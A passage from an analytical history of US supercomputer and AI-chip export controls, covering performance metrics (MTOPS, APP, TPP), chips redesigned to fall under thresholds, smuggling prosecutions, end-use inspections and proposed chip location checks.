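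The third step added the elements together. The fastest counted in full, and the exporter multiplied each of the others by a coefficient below one, because processors that share a job lose time waiting for one another. The coefficient was 0.75 for processors that shared a memory, so four processors of 408 MTOPS would rate 408 + 3 × 0.75 × 408, or 1,326 MTOPS, rather than their sum of 1,632. Later chips contained several computing elements, most of which the formula had already discounted in rating a single chip, so it discounted additional chips less. In 2000 the government expected a computer with four new 6,100-MTOPS processors to rate about 24,000 MTOPS, close to their sum of 24,400.

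If the processors had separate memories, the coefficient fell as their number grew. It was 0.75 for processors 2 to 32, 0.60 for 33 to 64, 0.45 for 65 to 256 and 0.30 for any beyond that. A machine with 512 of the 408-MTOPS processors would rate about 84,000 MTOPS, or 40 per cent of the sum of their individual ratings.

CTP took some account of the links between these processors. With some exceptions, a processor counted for less if its links carried under 20 megabytes a second, so one with links of 10 megabytes a second counted half. But a processor with links of 200 megabytes a second counted no more than one with links of 20. Exporters did not add together the ratings of computers joined by a local area network, so a hundred PCs on an office network had the rating of one PC.

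### What the rating left out

CTP measured how much arithmetic a computer could do if the data always arrived in time, but processors often wait for data. GAO reported in December 2000 that the measure did not account for the time needed to fetch data from memory, the way processors were connected, or the speed of the bus, the wires that carry data inside a computer. Two computers with the same rating could therefore differ a good deal in their speed on real programs.

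In December 1997 officials, manufacturers and academics met under Defense Department sponsorship to judge how large the error was. They found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They still considered CTP adequate for a single processor, but wanted the government to review it every two years. An error of that size was probably tolerable at the time, because the civilian threshold for China doubled about every 15 months on average between 1996 and 2002.

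The 1995 Stanford study, *Building on the Basics*, was more concerned with the jobs that a rating of arithmetic speed could not describe. The first of its three premises, that some important problems needed fast computers, also assumed that speed mattered most for those problems and that one number could measure it. This was reasonable for designing a warhead on a single large machine, but much less so for command and intelligence systems, which depend on computers exchanging data. The study concluded that the controls hardly affected many such uses, and that the government should not imagine it was holding rivals back.

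CTP also did not reflect a computer's physical size. The study described a forthcoming Cray computer, the size of a mailbox and weighing 32 pounds, that would perform 20 billion operations a second. An aircraft could carry that computer, but not a roomful of equipment with the same CTP. The formula also excluded processors that only ran disks, displays or communications, so a computer built to take in a heavy stream of radar data did not get a higher rating for that ability.

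### Clusters of ordinary computers

Clustering exposed the largest gap between a computer's rating and the computing power a buyer could obtain. In May 1999 a committee of industry and government experts told the Commerce Department that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed the figure in February 2000. When GAO published the figure in December 2000, the threshold for tier 3 countries was 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Another Indian computing centre, which was on the Entity List, was advertising its own design for clusters of workstations.

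Livermore's analysts thought clusters had become far easier to build in three years. Linking the computers added 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. The software for clusters was widely available, some of it free, and universities around the world taught students to program them. The analysts wrote that controlling single machines while ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

The weapons laboratories also knew the drawbacks of clusters. Livermore estimated that clusters achieved at most about a third of the performance of the best parallel computers. Officials at Los Alamos, the other main design laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build. A large computing centre has to schedule hundreds of calculations and move their data between computers, disks and archives. Supercomputer manufacturers supply software for this, but the owner of a home-made cluster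 may have to do it by hand. Livermore thought this would be less of a problem for India and China than for the United States, because those countries had many skilled workers at low wages. Other specialists said that clusters might never suit problems that could not be divided, or battlefield systems that needed immediate answers.

The figure of 70,000 also needs care because it is in MTOPS, the unit that GAO was calling invalid. GAO warned against multiplying one computer's MTOPS by the number of computers in a cluster, since this ignores the time they spend distributing tasks and exchanging results. The figure is good evidence that clusters had far more raw arithmetic capacity than the threshold allowed, but weaker evidence that they could do the same work as a single machine of 70,000 MTOPS. President Clinton's reports to Congress in 2000 described the spread of clusters but did not mention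 that clusters had already passed the new thresholds.

### The alternatives in 2000

GAO collected 12 ideas for fixing the controls, seven of which would have changed what officials measured. Neither GAO nor the Commerce Department had fully assessed the ideas.

| What officials would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of processors | Experts did not agree on what counts as one processor |
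| Power used per MTOPS, relative to the size of the computer's box | Two equally fast computers could score differently because of their boxes |
| Speed on a standard test, such as Linpack | The score changes with the operating system, and designers could work around the test |
| Sales, with a product freed once enough had sold in the United States | The data might be unreliable and had no connection with security |
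| Whether the computer was fast enough for the public list of the top 500 | The list relies on Linpack |
| Speed of the equipment linking computers | Companies around the world sold such equipment cheaply |
| Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor exchanges data with its main memory | The Defense Department was still studying how to do it |

The other five ideas were to raise the threshold to the performance clusters could reach, to rate each computer by the highest speed its buyer could upgrade it to, to protect military software, to monitor exported computers remotely, and to prepare American forces for rivals with better computing.

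The director of the Pentagon's programme for modernising its own computers proposed using memory bandwidth to separate traditional supercomputers, such as those of Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, from machines built out of mass-market parts. The industry sold only about 300 traditional supercomputers a year, so governments could realistically have kept track of them. These supercomputers also handled problems that clusters could not.

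In 2001, *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the export regulations, already restricted equipment for connecting computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes a second. But it exempted the devices that attach a computer to an ordinary network, which were the ones needed to build a cluster.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

GAO had recommended that a panel of experts examine all these ideas. GAO recorded the recommendation as carried out because the Commerce Department's advisory committee met in the spring and summer of 2004 and agreed on a new formula. But the committee's task was to replace MTOPS, which was narrower than what GAO had proposed.

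The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. The exporter takes each processor's peak rate in trillions of operations a second, multiplies it by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind, and adds up the results to get a total in weighted teraflops (WT). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP had rated cheap processors too close to vector supercomputers, which did better on many important applications. The weights roughly reflect the share of peak speed that each kind of processor achieved in practice.

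Cheap processors had gained part of their high CTP from instructions for sound and video, which work on short numbers. A 500-megahertz Pentium III of 1999 would have rated 500 × 1.167, or 583 MTOPS, on its older floating-point unit alone. But its new instructions let it do two 32-bit additions and two 32-bit multiplications per cycle. The formula counted the adder and the multiplier as separate elements, each rated at 1,000 × 2/3, or 667, so the total was 667 + 0.75 × 667, or 1,167 MTOPS. The rating doubled although the chip was no faster at 64-bit scientific work. The Bureau of Industry and Security also gave a factor of two as the largest overstatement from such instructions. APP removed this overstatement by ignoring short numbers.

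The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) applies the formula to several machines, three of which show how it treats clusters.

| Machine | Calculation | APP in WT |
|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E with 1,024 vector processors | 0.9 × 0.018 × 1,024 | 16.6 |
| Cray XT3 with 1,024 AMD Opteron processors | 0.3 × 0.0052 × 1,024 | 1.6 |
| Cluster of four-processor Opteron computers on an Ethernet network, of any size | 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4 | 0.006 |

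The threshold was 0.75 WT, and the XT3 scored more than twice that. A cluster of 256 of the Opteron computers would have as many processors as the XT3, running at the same speed, but would score 1/120 of the threshold. The scores differ because Cray designed its own network for the XT3, and under the guide, exporters add processors together only when a specially designed network connects them. A cluster on a standard network gets the score of just one of its computers, even if the network is InfiniBand, a fast type often used in supercomputers.

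The government deliberately set the threshold at 0.75 WT, partly because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. APP therefore left the problem of clustering unsolved and confined the controls to machines that a few companies made with their own technology, which is close to what the Stanford study had recommended.

APP also left out memory and the speed of links. The Bureau of Industry and Security had considered formulas that included them, but rejected those formulas because the terms were hard to define and manufacturers would have had to disclose more confidential information. APP remains in the export regulations for finished computers. It is nearly useless for AI because AI developers mostly use the short numbers that it does not count.

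### TPP and performance density

A modern AI model works well with numbers of 16 or 8 bits, sometimes fewer, and shorter numbers let a chip do more operations at once. Total Processing Performance (TPP) counts them in proportion to their length:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the silicon made with modern types of transistor. The table applies both measures to three Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds for 16-bit numbers.

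| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Area in mm² | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 (for China) | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

The A100 is only 4 per cent above the main TPP limit of 4,800 and 2 per cent above the density limit of 5.92, so officials probably chose both limits with that chip in mind.

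Even this simple formula required decisions about what to count. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) notes that the 2022 version used the length of an operation's inputs or its output, whichever was greater, and that the government soon changed this to the inputs alone. TPP also excludes gains from sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips numbers known to be zero. Manufacturers often count the skipped operations in their advertised speeds, and doing the same in TPP would double the A100's score.

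There is no fixed conversion rate between MTOPS, weighted teraflops and TPP because each formula weights the same operation differently. The next table gives the weight of one operation under each formula, with a 64-bit operation set to 1.

| Length of the numbers | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

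The H100 and the H20 show how much the choice of measure matters. The H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 but 67 times the APP, because it can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second and the H20 about one trillion. The government faced the same difficulty in 2006, when it had to restate its old MTOPS limits in weighted teraflops (WT). To convert the limit of 6 MTOPS that applied to countries such as Syria, the Bureau of Industry and Security chose a chip with about that rating, the Intel 386 of the 1980s, and calculated its APP as 0.00001 WT, rounded up. Another chip rated at 6 MTOPS could have had a different APP.

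Hawkins and Vuduc propose to end the succession of formulas by measuring computing the way engineers measure communication. Their unit is the number of bits of information that a processor's output carries about its input each second. TPP is a rough approximation of it. The unit would allow fair comparisons between number formats, and they suggest extending it to memory and the links between chips. So far they have applied it to number formats and simple operations, but have not rated a chip.

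### Chips designed to fall below the limits

Manufacturers warned in 2000 that computer designers could get around any standard test the government adopted. Nvidia got around the first AI chip rule within weeks. That rule, of October 2022, restricted only chips that reached both its limit on total processing performance (TPP) and its limit on link speed. The link speed limit was 600 gigabytes a second, exactly what the A100 offered. Nvidia reduced the chip's link speed to 400, left its processing performance unchanged, and sold it in China as the A800. It later reduced the H100's link speed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 for the Chinese version, the H800, which still had a TPP more than three times the limit.

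The Stanford researchers were right that the links between processors matter, and the 2022 rule took those links into account. But an additional measure closes a gap only if exceeding either limit alone triggers the control.

Slower links make training less efficient, but good software can recover much of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and arranged the work so that the chips exchanged data while they were calculating. Builders of clusters in the 1990s used similar methods to make up for slow networks.

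In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and added a test of performance density. A chip made with the H100's technology but a quarter of its area would have a TPP of 3,956, below the main limit, and a buyer could combine four of them to match an H100. But its density would still be 19.4, and any chip with a density of at least 5.92 needs a licence once its TPP reaches 1,600. A chip one-tenth the size of the H100 would fall below that threshold, with a TPP of 1,582, but the buyer would need ten of them to match each H100, along with the extra links and memory.

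Dividing performance by a physical size has a distant precedent in the power measure that the Commerce Department's advisers rejected in 2000. They objected that the size of a computer's box had little to do with what the computer could do. Silicon area is a better choice because it is expensive, and manufacturers do not waste it without a reason. But the limits gave Nvidia a reason to waste it. The H20 has as much silicon as the H100, with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled, which lowers both its TPP and its density. Companies had to notify the government before selling less powerful chips if the chips had a TPP of at least 2,400, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 fell just below both thresholds, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

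BIS also made an exception for chips that manufacturers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. These needed a licence only if their TPP was 4,800 or more, whatever their density. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scored about 5,300, so the company made a Chinese version that scored about 4,700. Officials thus relied on how the manufacturer presented a chip, as well as on its performance number, to separate gaming chips from AI chips.

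### The H20's memory

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed matters because a language model generates its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the chip has to read the model's weights to produce each one.

A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read it about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so for a single user they can generate at most about 57 and 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes either chip less than a millisecond, so the H100's faster arithmetic brings almost no benefit.

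A data centre normally serves many users at once, and a chip can read the weights once for all of them. If we ignore the other data the chips have to read, the H20 would reach the limit of its arithmetic at about 40 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 300. With enough users, the H100 could produce nearly seven times as many tokens in total as the H20, in line with its TPP. A single score cannot show that the H20 is weak for some jobs and strong for others. For a single user, TPP is off by a factor of eight in comparing the two chips, whereas experts in 1997 found that CTP was off by a factor of two.

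BIS did not at first change its formula to deal with this. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. According to Nvidia's account to investors, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The January 2026 rule then set two limits for the chips that China might buy, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, and excluded any chip that reached either one.

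Nvidia's H200, with a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, meets both conditions. So does AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and apparently determined the first limit. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, fails both.

The Pentagon's idea of controlling memory bandwidth entered the export rules 25 years after GAO recorded it. It was probably easier to apply to AI chips than to the computers of 2000. An AI chip's fastest memory is in the same package as the processor, and the manufacturer publishes its bandwidth, whereas a supercomputer's memory could vary from one customer to the next.

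### The defence of a single number

The Stanford researchers criticised CTP but thought it worked about as well as any performance measure could. They noted that no test program gave accurate results for more than a fraction of computers across many kinds of work. CoCom's members had also wanted a measure that did not depend on software, because a computer's score would otherwise change with the program it was running. The researchers described CTP as a rough guide meant to help officials quickly pick out the sales they should examine closely. An error of a factor of two does little harm for that purpose, because an official can look at the buyer, the memory and the network once a sale has been picked out.

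The Bureau of Industry and Security said such a rating must be easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit, and must produce one number for each computer. APP meets these conditions well because an exporter can usually calculate it from a published data sheet. CTP met them less well by the end of its use, because exporters sometimes needed confidential details of a chip's design, and experts who had those details could still disagree about the result. TPP is simpler than either. Nvidia and the government have argued over whether China should have the H20, but they have not publicly disagreed about the chip's score.

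A rough number is adequate when officials review the sales above it and approve most of them, as they did for tier 3 in the late 1990s. The AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023 relied on the number much more heavily. Officials refused most sales to China above the limits, while most chips below them could go to ordinary buyers without review. A difference of 1 or 2 per cent in a chip's score could therefore decide whether Nvidia had a product to sell there. A server manufacturer in 1998 had much less to gain from redesigning a machine to avoid needing a licence, because it would probably have received one. The January 2026 rule partly returned to the older practice, since officials again have to consider who is buying a chip within its limits.

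## Whether governments can find out who uses an exported machine

When a licence depends on the buyer, officials need to know who the buyer is, whether they keep the machine and how they use it. In the 1990s officials often found out late. A Russian minister was the first to publicly disclose two of the decade's best-known cases.

### Three sales to weapons institutes

On 13 January 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, announced at a press conference that his ministry had acquired five American supercomputers, one from IBM and four from Silicon Graphics. Diamond (1997), in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*, reported that Russia wanted them to check its warheads without test explosions. The Commerce Department had turned down two similar sales three months earlier.

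According to the Justice Department's account in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), IBM's Russian subsidiary began negotiating with the Arzamas-16 weapons laboratory in early 1995 and knew what the laboratory did. In February 1996 IBM applied for a licence to sell the laboratory a single large machine. While the application was pending, the subsidiary arranged for a Russian reseller to supply 16 smaller computers and the switches to connect them. The computers reached the laboratory in early October, shortly before Commerce refused the licence. A seventeenth computer left for Arzamas-16 in February 1997, a month after Mikhailov's press conference.

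Dividing the purchase did not make it legal, because any computer for nuclear weapons work needed a licence. But it suggests that a leading weapons laboratory considered a cluster an acceptable substitute for the machine it could not get. Miller (1998) reported in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* that the subsidiary had told IBM's headquarters the computers were for oilfield research.

In July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts. It paid the $8.5 million fine and a civil penalty of $171,000 on sales worth $2.1 million. Commerce also barred it from exporting for two years, but suspended the ban.

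Official reports differ on the number of machines. GAO counts 17, while McLoughlin and Fergusson, writing for the Congressional Research Service, count 16, probably because they left out the second shipment. Russia refused to return the 16 and said it did not know where the other one was, according to the Arms Control Association's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale*. After two years of talks, Russia moved the 16 to a new civilian computing centre in the same town, now called Sarov. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* dates the announcement to 30 September 1999.

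Silicon Graphics sold four servers, worth $650,000, to Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's other main weapons laboratory. The buyer used its formal name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, and said it would model radioactive pollution of water. The company checked that the institute was not on the government's list of barred buyers and shipped the servers without a licence. A civilian institute could have received them without one, since each was rated at 3,000 to 4,400 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Seek Compromise Over Disputed Computers*. But a Commerce spokesperson said that checking the list was not enough, because the law required exporters to know their customers.

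Silicon Graphics insisted in 1997 that it had obeyed the law. In 2003 it pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced another $182,000 in civil penalties, which also covered illegal exports to Israel and missing reports on sales to three other countries. By then more than six years had passed since the sale, and ordinary desktop computers were overtaking the servers.

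The third case involved a Sun Microsystems computer and a longer chain of sellers. In December 1996, a Hong Kong reseller sold the computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before delivery, someone resold it to the "Changsha Science and Technology Institute", which the reseller told Sun was an educational institution. A Commerce enforcement official asked the American embassy about the Changsha institute and told Sun what he learned, and Sun began trying to recover the computer.

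According to the Cox Committee, China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military ties. It then said that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was a company that reportedly belonged to the state commission for defence industry. McLoughlin and Fergusson instead describe the institute as a weapons research facility run by the Chinese army. In both accounts, the buyer was military. The computer returned to the United States in November 1997, on the 6th according to the committee and on the 9th according to the Bureau of Export Administration.

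In the same testimony, the Bureau of Export Administration said that officials had completed 17 inspections of fast computers in tier 3 countries so far that year, all with favourable results, and that the bureau had opened four investigations into exports of such computers to China and Russia.

### What an inspector could see

These inspections were post-shipment verifications, in which an American official visits the buyer after delivery. Under Commerce's guidelines, as GAO described them in 2004, the official was to find the goods, account for the whole shipment, confirm that the buyer was using them in line with the licence, and note any evasive answers.

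With a computer, the first two tasks are fairly easy and the third is very hard. A server simulating a warhead looks the same as one processing insurance claims. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories told GAO in 1998 that hiding a computer's real work was easy, and that the visiting officials had no computer training. An expert could examine the machine's internal logs, but this was expensive and intrusive. Commerce said it no longer reviewed such logs, had made no short-notice visits and monitored no computers remotely. It left the safeguard plans to the exporters, so the plans' strict conditions depended largely on companies that wanted to keep their customers.

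GAO's 2004 review covered all dual-use goods and found that inspectors did not always see the goods. Between 2000 and 2002 Commerce approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern and checked 428 of them. In 104 of those checks officials visited the importer instead of the user, and in 62 they gave a favourable rating without seeing the item. GAO also visited or spoke with 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, and only five had a copy of the conditions they were supposed to obey.

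The inspectors themselves were more confident about computers. About two-thirds of those who answered GAO's survey said it was easy to judge whether a computer's user was following the licence conditions. They may have been thinking of conditions such as a ban on connecting the machine to an outside network, which an official can check more easily than the purpose of a program.

A company that had an unfavourable inspection went on a confidential watch list but could still receive licences. Commerce officials told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with an inspection. Inspections may have deterred some buyers from moving a machine, but enforcement records would not show this.

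### Inspections in China

The 1998 Act required officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to a tier 3 country. In the first year under the Act, companies exported 390 such machines and officials visited 104, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Report* (1999). China received 191 of the machines, far fewer than the 434 that exporters had planned to send there in the first nine months of 1998. Officials made one visit in China.

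China had refused such visits since the early 1980s, saying they violated its sovereignty. In June 1998 it agreed to cooperate, but the Cox Committee called the terms "useless". China treated American requests as non-binding and decided whether and when a visit took place. A Chinese ministry would carry out the inspection, and American diplomats could attend only by invitation. Visits had to take place within six months of the computer's arrival. A Commerce official gave the committee a milder account, saying the ministry inspected the machine with the American commercial attaché present.

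The agreement did not cover machines exported before 26 June 1998. At first it also excluded most later sales, because they did not meet its terms. Commerce planned to tell exporters to obtain certificates from the Chinese government so that it could request more visits, but the Chinese office that would issue them reportedly had a staff of five.

The agreement worked better than the committee expected. In 2000 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the hundredth check in China since the 1998 summit, most of them on high-performance computers. In January 2002 Michael Garcia, who ran export enforcement at Commerce, reported 42 checks in the previous 12 months (Garcia 2002, in *Commerce Official Cites Need for New Export Administration Act*).

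By then about 700 inspections were outstanding, which would have taken nearly 17 years at 42 a year. Congress had let the inspection threshold rise for new exports, but Commerce believed the law still required visits to obsolete machines that had been above the threshold when they were shipped. Garcia complained that these visits kept his staff from more important ones. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced computers with possible military uses.

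### False buyers for AI servers

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation, which estimated that $1 billion worth passed through South-East Asia in three months of 2025. Prosecutors have firmer evidence for their figures, such as purchase orders, bank records and emails, but the figures cover only the schemes that investigators have found.

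One of those purchase orders gives a rough price per chip. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. The order was for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips at about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). If each server held the usual eight chips, the price was about $35,000 a chip. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 28,000 chips. Newer chips cost more, so the true number may be lower, but each would also be more powerful.

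The largest prosecution involves about $2.5 billion of servers, or some 70,000 chips by the same calculation. Together, those chips would have about a quarter of the computing power of the biggest data centre of late 2025, although they may have gone to many buyers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a sales manager and a contractor. The contractor pleaded guilty that October, and the co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant.

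The indictment describes a December 2025 inspection in which a Commerce officer came to look at servers that were supposedly in storage. The servers had already gone to China, and the contractor had helped set up dummies in their place, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. GAO had complained in 1998 that a visit showed only where a computer was, but in this case the visit did not reliably show even the location.

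Some schemes are much smaller. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with exporting hundreds of Nvidia chips, including at least 50 H200s, through a front company with the name of an estate agency. Nvidia replied that smuggled chips are a poor basis for a data centre because it does not support or repair them (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). Milhollin had made a similar point about equipment that leaked through CoCom. Earlier in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a claim that is hard to defend after the later prosecutions.

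The closest parallel to the false buyer in the Changsha case is Huawei, which obtained nearly three million chip dies from Taiwan's TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through intermediaries that concealed who the chips were for. An inspector visiting an importer could not have uncovered this, because the deception took place before the factory had made anything. Since January 2025, American rules have required chip factories to check who is behind a customer's name before they deliver.

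### Machines that report their own location

The Cox Committee considered ways to automate some of the inspector's work. It drew on a 1996 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which proposed attaching electronic tags to exported equipment. A tag would find its position by satellite and send it, encrypted, to the United States. Some tags might also report what the equipment was doing. RAND had in mind large items such as machine-tool cells and helicopter engines. It warned that buyers would choose untagged goods unless every seller used the tags, and that tagging should never be the only form of oversight.

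The committee also described four safeguards for computers that American developers had been working on in 1994:

- an operating system that would run only approved programs
- a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, that kept a permanent log
- software that stopped the computer unless the manufacturer renewed it at fixed times
- programs that searched activity logs for suspicious work

Unlike the tags, these measures dealt with how the buyer used the computer. Nobody had shown that any of them was cheap, sensitive enough to catch most illegal work, and hard to defeat. The authorities the committee consulted doubted that manufacturers would soon adopt them widely.

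Location checks for AI chips revive the idea of the tag but don't need a satellite receiver. In the best-known method, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Mainland China is about twice as far. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer unless its secret key leaks.

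Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. It could have exposed the dummy servers, since a dummy cannot produce a real chip's proof of identity. But a chip that is not connected to the internet will not respond, and officials cannot tell from the lack of a response where the chip has gone, so they would still have to investigate.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a version from July 2025, allowed two alternatives to the server method: periodic audits at the buyer's site, or an American company's certificate that it still controlled the chips. An exporter could have met the requirement with much the same kind of visit that Commerce made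 in the 1990s.

As of 5 December 2026, the bill is not law, but congressional leaders have agreed to include it in the defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the proposal, used RAND's old word for the idea when she said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", Eastland reported.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD, strongly opposes the bill, arguing that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" would damage trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The word "unproven" is harder to defend now that Nvidia has announced its own technology that could meet some of the requirements. The concern about trust is better founded. The Cox Committee noted in 1999 that China wanted American computers but feared they would expose it to viruses and attacks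 on its information systems. A chip that reports to a foreign server may raise the same fear, even if it sends only its location.

### Users who never touch the machine

A location check cannot detect a foreign user who works over a network, because the chip is where its owner said it would be. The Cox Committee found this problem at the American nuclear weapons laboratories, whose computers were far faster than any China could buy. Foreign scientists used some of these computers, and hundreds of students and staff at five universities, as many as half of them foreign nationals, had access through a joint research programme.

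The committee thought that the laboratories should often have applied for export licences. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Commerce staff could not remember any such application from a weapons laboratory. The laboratories did not measure their machines in MTOPS. One modest computer that foreigners used was well above the licensing threshold. The committee said that without a system for auditing the programs, a laboratory could not rule out that Chinese intelligence was testing weapons designs on its machines.

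The committee may have read the rule too broadly. It described the rule as requiring a licence to release technology or source code, but a visitor can run a program on a fast computer without learning how to build one. BIS later took the narrower view when it advised that selling computing capacity was not an export.

The November 2026 rule restricting chip rentals to Chinese companies can also apply to chips already in a data centre. An operator may need a licence if it starts using them to provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, as Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The pending Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require licences for remote use itself where it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The White House has added provisions on overseas data centres to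 the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

A data centre operator can keep better records of its customers than a computer dealer could in the 1990s. The operator knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It may not know what the customer's programs do, or whether the customer is acting for someone else, as the reseller in the Arzamas-16 case was.

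## Whether controls cost sales and create foreign rivals

Even an enforceable control may do more harm than good. Computer makers in the 1990s complained that export controls drove their customers to foreign competitors, and Nvidia has made the same complaint about AI chips. The complaint combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that controls reduce American companies' sales, and the second is that they lead the buyer's country to build its own industry, which may later compete with American companies elsewhere. A company can lose a sale without gaining a rival, because the buyer may go without. A country can also build its own computers while importing all the American ones it is allowed to have.

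### Sales lost in the 1990s

The largest estimate in the older debate came from the National Academy of Sciences, which estimated in 1987 that export controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. In *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a paper from about 1991, Robert Kuttner blamed much of the damage on delay and uncertainty. The US government refused only 1 or 2 per cent of licence applications, but it took an average of 54 days to process one, while Japan's trade ministry took two or three days. About 90 per cent of the applications were for sales within the West. Customers who were unsure of getting the next shipment or model looked for another supplier.

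That estimate covered all controlled goods, at a time when about 40 per cent of American industrial exports needed some form of licence, so it is weak evidence about fast computers in the following decade. The best evidence on those computers is from 1998, when GAO asked American manufacturers and their foreign subsidiaries which sales they had lost. None could name a sale in a tier 3 country that had gone to a foreign competitor, and none of the subsidiaries blamed American paperwork for a lost sale.

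American companies had few foreign competitors to lose sales to. Three Japanese companies sold computers worldwide, but two had sold no fast machines to tier 3 countries, and the third, Fujitsu, gave figures only by region. A British company had never sold a machine outside the European Union. One German company had made a few sales of machines above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. Japan, Germany and Britain also had controls much like the American ones. The law defined foreign availability as an unrestricted foreign supply large enough and good enough to defeat the control. GAO concluded that machines above 2,000 MTOPS did not meet that definition for tier 3 countries.

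The Commerce Department objected that several foreign manufacturers did compete with American ones. When GAO asked for data, the department cited studies from 1995. GAO staff had visited Singapore and found that it could not yet make high-performance computers.

GAO's finding has limits, though. Its staff did the work in the first half of 1998, when civilian buyers in China could import machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, so few sales were at risk. GAO also counted only sales that went to a foreign competitor, so it would have missed a Chinese institute that settled for a smaller American machine or bought none. And because the other suppliers had controls too, the finding is better evidence of how many sales companies lose under shared restrictions than of how many they would lose if the United States acted alone.

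The licensed trade was very small by fiscal year 2004. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that applications to export computer equipment, technology and software to China came to $35 million that year, while American companies exported $780 million of computers and components there. Applications were worth about 4.5 per cent of the trade, and China took only about 3 per cent of American computer exports. Critics of the industry could fairly say that controls on this scale did not threaten its research budget, although the case for lifting them assumed that they did. But the licensed trade was small partly because the government had raised the licensing threshold to 190,000 MTOPS. If it had kept the 1996 limits, much more of the $780 million would have needed a licence. Nobody seems to have made a good estimate of what that would have cost.

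### India's Param

India started its supercomputer programme after the United States refused to sell it the model it wanted. In the later 1980s the United States let India buy only a less powerful Cray, for weather forecasting and under safeguards. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, in Pune, to build a supercomputer at home. The centre had a machine called Param by 1991 and an improved version, the Param 8600, in 1992.

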